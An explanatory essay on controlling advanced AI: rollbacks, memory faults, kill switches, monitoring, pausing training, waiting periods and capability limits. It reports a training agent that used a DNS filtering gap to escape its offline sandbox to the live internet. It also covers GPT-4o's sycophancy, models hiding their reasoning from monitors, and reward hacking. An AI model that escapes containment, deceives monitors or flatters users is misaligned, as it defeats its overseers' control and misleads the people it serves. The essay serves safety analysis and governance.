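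Developers don't always know how far back to go. OpenAI knew which update had caused the sycophancy, but a fault in Composer might have entered at any of the last 100 checkpoints. If Composer's developer has kept them all and can test for the fault reliably, it can test the middle one, then the middle of whichever half contains the change, and so on. Seven tests are enough to find the first bad version among 100. This assumes that the fault persisted once it appeared. A behaviour that grew slowly has no first bad version, so somebody has to decide how much of it is acceptable. Going back 60 checkpoints also discards the improvements made since then.

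Restoring the weights doesn't change what caused the fault. If Cursor had gone back to a checkpoint that asked fewer questions but kept the same reward, training would have pushed the model to ask more questions again. Engineers must also remove any data the bad version produced, or the restored model may learn from it. A rollback also can't undo an email the agent has sent or bad advice a user has followed.

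### Learning stored in an agent's memory

All of these controls can miss what an agent learns without any change to its weights. *Understanding the Architecture of Coding Agents* (2026) explains that before each call to the model, the agent's software combines the system prompt, the task and the information in its memory. If a faulty model wrongly notes that "the customer database is only a test copy", the agent will receive that note again in later jobs for as long as it stays in memory. Rolling back to the earlier model doesn't remove the note, so the restored model could delete the database because of it.

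How the software uses stored material also affects performance. *From Memory to Guide* (2026) tested several ways of giving a coding agent the same bank of stored skills, with three runs on each of four tasks. The agent passed 173 checks with the standard method. It passed 229 (32% more) when a separate component turned the relevant skills into guidance for the current step, but 149 (14% fewer) when a component only selected skills. Four tasks are too few for a general estimate, but either difference would count as a significant update if a company had produced it by changing the model's weights.

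Developers could control memory much as they control checkpoints. They could record which version wrote each note and when, save copies, and delete everything that a faulty version wrote. Testing is harder because an agent with 10,000 users may have 10,000 different memories. The developer can't test the new weights with all of them or, for privacy reasons, even read them all. OpenAI found that users' stored memories sometimes made GPT-4o's sycophancy worse, though it had no evidence that they did so in general. A developer could test each update with an empty memory, with a sample from users who agree to it, and with invented notes that contain mistakes. Comparing the three would at least show how much of the agent's behaviour comes from its notes.

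## Stopping a system and slowing development

OpenAI took about a day to roll back GPT-4o. That delay is tolerable when a chatbot flatters people, but far too long when an agent is breaking into another company's computers. In that case, somebody has to halt the system at once, before anyone knows why it misbehaved. A company can also slow development earlier by delaying its next model until people understand the current one better.

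### What a working stop requires

An AI system needs a person with the authority to stop it, agreed grounds for doing so, a technical means, a safe state to return to and regular tests. The red button on a factory machine works because people arranged all of these in advance. Any worker may press it without asking a manager, and everyone knows that a trapped sleeve is reason enough. The button cuts power to the motor, the machine is harmless once it stands still, and an engineer checks the button regularly.

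OpenAI's safeguards failed on 20 September 2026. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) reports that an agent in a training run, which was supposed to search an offline copy of the web, reached a public chatbot on the live internet. The agent had found a gap in the filtering of the Domain Name System, which turns website names into network addresses. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that the company's kill switch also failed.

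OpenAI had a safety case for this work, a structured, evidence-based argument about its risks. It assumed that the model could not reach the live internet and that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded. When the first assumption proved false, OpenAI stopped the run. It then paused all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models until engineers had confirmed that the gap was closed and testers had attacked the system again. Writing assumptions down is useful because finding that one is false gives people a definite reason to stop, even if nobody has been harmed yet.

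In October OpenAI announced that it had resumed reinforcement learning and internal use of its most advanced models. It had first tightened its security controls and barred internet access for frontier training, according to KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*.

### An hour to decide, 35 seconds to stop

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026) had already set out who must act on an alarm. Detectors check the model's activations at every token and pass anything suspicious to more powerful AI investigators. The company aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of detecting concerning activity. If the alert concerns a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it goes to the safety, security and research teams. They have 30 minutes to establish that the alert is false, and OpenAI expects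 them to pause the activity if they can't.

Pausing when in doubt makes sense if a needless pause is cheap compared with the harm it might prevent. Let $p$ be the chance that the alert is real, $H$ the harm if the activity continues and $C$ the cost of a needless pause. Pausing is better when $pH > (1-p)C$, or

$$p > \frac{C}{C+H}$$

If a pause costs \$1 million and a real breach would cost \$50 million, the teams should pause whenever the chance of a breach is above 2%. A rule this cautious only works for rare, serious alerts, because a company that paused for each of the thousands of daily alerts in the earlier monitoring example could hardly run its systems.

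OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a technical system for stopping models. The system connects every job that runs a model in the company's research infrastructure, and halts the model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop.

A halt within 35 seconds is fast, but by the August timings an hour could pass between the first sign of trouble and the decision to stop. The halt itself would then account for about 1% of the delay. An agent that took an action every ten seconds would take about 360 actions during that hour and three or four more before it stopped. Removing the human decision would therefore save far more time than making the switch faster. OpenAI has removed that decision in one clear case. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) reports that the work stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model in training has reached the internet.

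Control Room also halts models if it goes down itself. Railways have long used the same principle in air brakes, where pressure in a pipe holds the brakes off, so a broken pipe stops the train. However, this means a fault in Control Room can interrupt good research. If that happens often, engineers will be tempted to bypass Control Room.

The monitoring that triggers a stop also takes a lot of computing power. OpenAI estimated in August that it added roughly 20% to the computing needed to run the monitored models, which means about 17% less work from a fixed supply of computers.

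### Somewhere safe to stop

Halting a model's output is safe if the model was only writing text. Stopping an agent while it is moving customer records between databases could leave half of them in neither, so its designers have to make sure somebody can undo or finish the job. In a hospital, switching off an AI alarm leaves patients unwatched unless nurses take over. The University of Michigan Hospital could switch off its sepsis model during the pandemic because its doctors knew how to diagnose sepsis without it, and a hospital that had let this skill decline would have had a harder choice.

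Some programs and copies of a system can keep running after a stop. Control Room can't reach a program that an agent has already installed on another company's computer, or a copy of the weights that somebody has stolen. A company can stop only the copies it controls, so good security has to be in place before a stop is needed.

### Testing the switch

A stop that nobody uses can break without anyone noticing. Suppose faults that disable it occur at random, $\lambda$ times a year on average, and engineers discover and repair them only during tests, which take place every $T$ years. For small values of $\lambda T$, the chance that the stop is broken at any given moment is roughly

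$$\frac{\lambda T}{2}$$

If a fault disables the stop once every five years, yearly tests leave a 10% chance that the stop won't work when somebody needs it. Monthly tests reduce this to under 1%. The calculation assumes a steady rate of faults, but software changes probably cause many of them, so engineers should also test after every major change.

A useful test includes the teams who would have to pause the job. The company could stage a convincing false breach at three in the morning and time how long they take to do it. If they spend 50 minutes looking for a manager, they don't in practice have the authority that the written rule gives them.

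### Stopping between stages

A model is easier to stop before people depend on it. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* divides a model's life into research, internal use and public release. The company requires a review before each new stage. During research, it contains the model in a sandbox. Before and during internal use, it tests the model's alignment and monitors the model closely. After release, it adds protection against misuse by customers.

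OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, goes further and argues that developers should have structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally these would be full safety cases like those in aviation or nuclear power. OpenAI calls this an aspiration, since each new level of ability brings behaviour that is hard to foresee. The incident eight days earlier illustrates the difficulty, because even a clear, well-organised safety case can depend on a network filter with a hole in it.

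These reviews also take place inside a company that loses money if it decides not to proceed. They are more convincing if outsiders can see the evidence, or at least learn how often a review has held a model back.

### Delaying the next model

OpenAI has also deliberately slowed its work. In August it reported a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release, and said its largest planned run was still on hold. It cited the Hugging Face incident and early evidence that its upcoming Astra model might have reached the critical level for cyberattacks in OpenAI's own safety framework. Engineers moved safety and alignment work to the new, more secure systems first, so that research that might justify resuming the other work could restart early.

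Anthropic delayed a model without having had an incident. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) announced that the company had put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, because it first wanted a higher standard of alignment and better security for the model's weights. He calls this delay very substantial, because American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic has also paused general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve.

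Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, expects less from the delay. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) estimates that it postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though he thinks the true figure is slightly higher. Anthropic hasn't stopped its research, so it can start the run in January with better methods than it had in November.

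Both can be right, because Amodei is counting how long one model is delayed and Lifland is counting how long the danger is delayed. But if Lifland is right, the company has also given up less of its technical lead than six weeks suggests. The delay may still be worthwhile for the security work. Nobody can recall stolen weights, so six weeks spent protecting them could matter more than delaying a dangerous ability by two or three days. Six weeks is probably too short to make much progress on interpretability.

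### Waiting before a model builds its successor

Amodei is more concerned about recursive self-improvement, in which AI models help build better ones. Companies already do this in small ways, such as having a model write code that filters training data. At the extreme, a model would build its successor with no human involvement or understanding, and the successor would do the same.

He proposes a waiting period between the two, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, during which a company could not use a significantly more capable model to improve the abilities of future models. Anthropic is experimenting with a 14-day version.

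How much this slows progress depends on how useful the new model is. Say it would let researchers work $s$ times as fast as the old one. During a wait of $T$ days they carry on with the old model and do work that would have taken $T/s$ days with the new one, so the wait costs them

$$T\left(1-\frac{1}{s}\right)$$

If the new model would make research 10% faster, a 14-day wait sets research back by little more than a day. If it would double the speed, the wait sets research back by seven days, or 28 days over four such generations of models. The rule therefore slows research only slightly while people do most of it, and slows it more as AI takes over, which is when people have the most trouble keeping up.

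Lifland's forecasts also show a larger effect than the single delay:

| Waiting period | Delay before AI fully automates AI research | Delay before AI can do nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks |
| 60 to 90 days | about 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |

These are medians with a wide range around them. The first row assumes that the wait stays in force throughout the period of rapid progress, which Anthropic hasn't committed to. The second assumes that it begins in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model, an assumption Lifland calls generous. A company that updates its models continuously could argue that no single update is "significantly" more capable, and so never wait.

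Fourteen days is enough time for automated tests and a short audit. METR and Redwood Research, for example, had six days for their investigation at OpenAI. But if the existing methods of reading a model's activations fail, fourteen days is too short to invent a new one. That is a good reason to let a regulator extend the wait, as Amodei suggests.

### Limits on how capable AI may become

Altman and Brockman's essay of 30 November proposes a different way to slow development. The first of OpenAI's two principles is that there should be "evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people", which could loosen as safety methods improve and people's own abilities grow. The second is that developers should have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each of a series of capability thresholds.

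Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reports that the first threshold should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. This is a sensible place to begin, since OpenAI is becoming less able to rely on written reasoning. It also gives companies a reason to build models that people can monitor, because a company that made its models harder to read would reach the threshold without the evidence needed to cross it. But how monitorable a model appears depends on the test. A company could meet the condition on ordinary tasks even if its model can hide its reasoning when told to.

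For capability, OpenAI proposes perplexity, which measures how well a pretrained model predicts text it hasn't seen. If the text has $N$ tokens and the model gave the $i$-th one a probability of $p_i$, the loss and the perplexity are

$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ln p_i, \qquad \text{perplexity} = e^{L}$$

A perplexity of 2 means that the model's predictions are, on average, as uncertain as a choice between two equally likely tokens. Pachocki (2026) argues in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that most other techniques in modern AI only harness the intelligence that comes from learning to predict, so a better predictor can become a more capable model.

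OpenAI measures this on private code that it keeps out of training. The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) reports that GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and that models began solving open mathematical problems once loss fell to about 0.76. By the formula above, perplexity fell from 2.7 to 2.1, and the typical probability of the correct token rose from 37% to 47%. That looks like a small change for such a large difference in ability, so a limit would have to be precise to the second decimal place.

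A company can calculate perplexity during pretraining, before anyone gives the model tools, and the measure reflects better methods as well as bigger computers. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a commenter from METR who is unsure that perplexity is the right metric but thinks it is much better than computing power alone, because much of the recent acceleration seems to come from using computers more efficiently.

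Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, replied on 4 December that the companies' scores can't be compared, because each company tests on its own code. One company's code may be more predictable than another's. A neutral body could test every model on the same secret texts, but it would have to keep replacing them, because a model that had seen them in training would score well from memory.

Kaplan's other objection, that a limit on perplexity would miss capability gained after pretraining, is harder to answer. GPT-4o and OpenAI's reasoning model o1 have almost the same loss, near 0.904, but score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal index of capability. The difference came from training after pretraining, so a perplexity limit would have treated them the same. If companies could no longer improve pretraining, Kaplan expects them to do more reinforcement learning instead, which he warns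 "may be a more dangerous path". Reward hacking also arises in reinforcement learning. Perplexity could still serve as an early warning, but a limit would need a second measure for the finished model.

### No number and no referee

OpenAI's essay doesn't give a value for the first limit. As Constantin points out, it also doesn't name anyone to check that companies comply or specify any consequences for those that don't. The education technologist Stephen Downes called the two principles a fancy way of saying that there are no limits.

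Downes's criticism is a little harsh. OpenAI presents its proposal as a starting point, and publishing the company's losses showed competitors where it stands. But Downes is right about the proposal's present force, because its limit has no number and so nobody can break it. Pachocki told MIT Technology Review that "we must establish a stopping point", and until somebody does, each company decides for itself whether its safeguards are sufficient.

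OpenAI argues that without shared rules a cautious company falls behind, and it says the September pause put it at a significant competitive disadvantage. Two companies might each prefer that both wait for better monitoring, but either one loses customers and staff if it waits alone. A promise to slow down together doesn't solve this unless each can verify that the other has slowed down, and they can't verify that from perplexity scores that each keeps private.

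Amodei has outlined American legislation that would require a risk assessment each time a company begins training a new frontier model or using one internally. Government agencies, or organisations they license, would test the models, and independent evaluators would work inside each company with roughly the same access as an employee. The government could block a release, or even internal training, if the risk to the public was unacceptable. The outline also includes the waiting period and a broader power to pace development. Anthropic has voluntarily begun working with embedded evaluators, and the White House Accord on Super Intelligence advocates similar steps for the rest of the industry.

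Lifland supports the assessments, the testing and the evaluators. He also thinks the government should be able to block models, even though its decisions will be disputed because the science of assessing risk is so immature. To slow development, he would rather limit how much computing power companies may use for AI research than decide model by model whether safeguards are good enough. Inspectors could probably measure computing power more easily than judge a safety case, though a fixed cap would slow development less as researchers learn to do more with the same computing power.

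OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* also calls for government measures that change AI companies' incentives, together with collective action by the companies. It says concrete proposals on pacing will come later.

### Do defence and safety research need stronger models?

Slowing development can also make people less safe, because they use AI for defence. In the same document, OpenAI argues that AI now gives cyber defenders a "defender's window", a brief period to find and repair weaknesses before the ability to exploit them becomes widespread. A company that withholds its best model leaves those weaknesses in place.

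This is a good argument for giving defenders early access to existing models, but a weaker one for building the next model quickly. If the window closes when attackers get comparable AI, slower progress keeps it open longer, provided the attackers' suppliers also slow down. Defenders also need time to install the repairs, and a more capable model doesn't necessarily give them that time.

OpenAI similarly argues that an automated AI researcher could also work on safety and help solve alignment. But a model that speeds up all research equally doesn't change which result comes first. Suppose safety researchers need 24 more months to learn how to control a dangerous system, and other researchers need 16 to build it. If AI doubles the speed of both groups, safety research takes 12 months and building the system takes 8, so the system still exists before anyone can control it. For safety to come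 first, AI would have to more than triple the speed of safety research while only doubling the speed of other research.

Companies can influence that ratio. Roger Dearnaley, commenting on the forum post *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), notes that Anthropic is also moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to alignment and safety. A waiting period tends to have the same effect, because it bars a new model only from capabilities work and still lets it find security flaws or audit other models. The boundary between capabilities and safety work won't always be clear, because a technique that makes a model follow instructions more reliably also makes it more useful. OpenAI itself concludes that the possible benefits don't justify rapid self-improvement, and that the decision should depend on human control and informed democratic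 choice.

The largest disagreement is about how much time people need. Amodei thinks stopping development is neither feasible nor desirable, since authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. He also thinks the right choices can make the risks very small. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts this optimism more than he argues for it. Lifland thinks making the risks very small will take many years of slower development. If US companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of China's, as Amodei estimates, the United States can't get those years by slowing down alone. Lifland would therefore pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and try very hard to negotiate a joint slowdown. If negotiations failed, he would resume research as slowly as the competition allowed.
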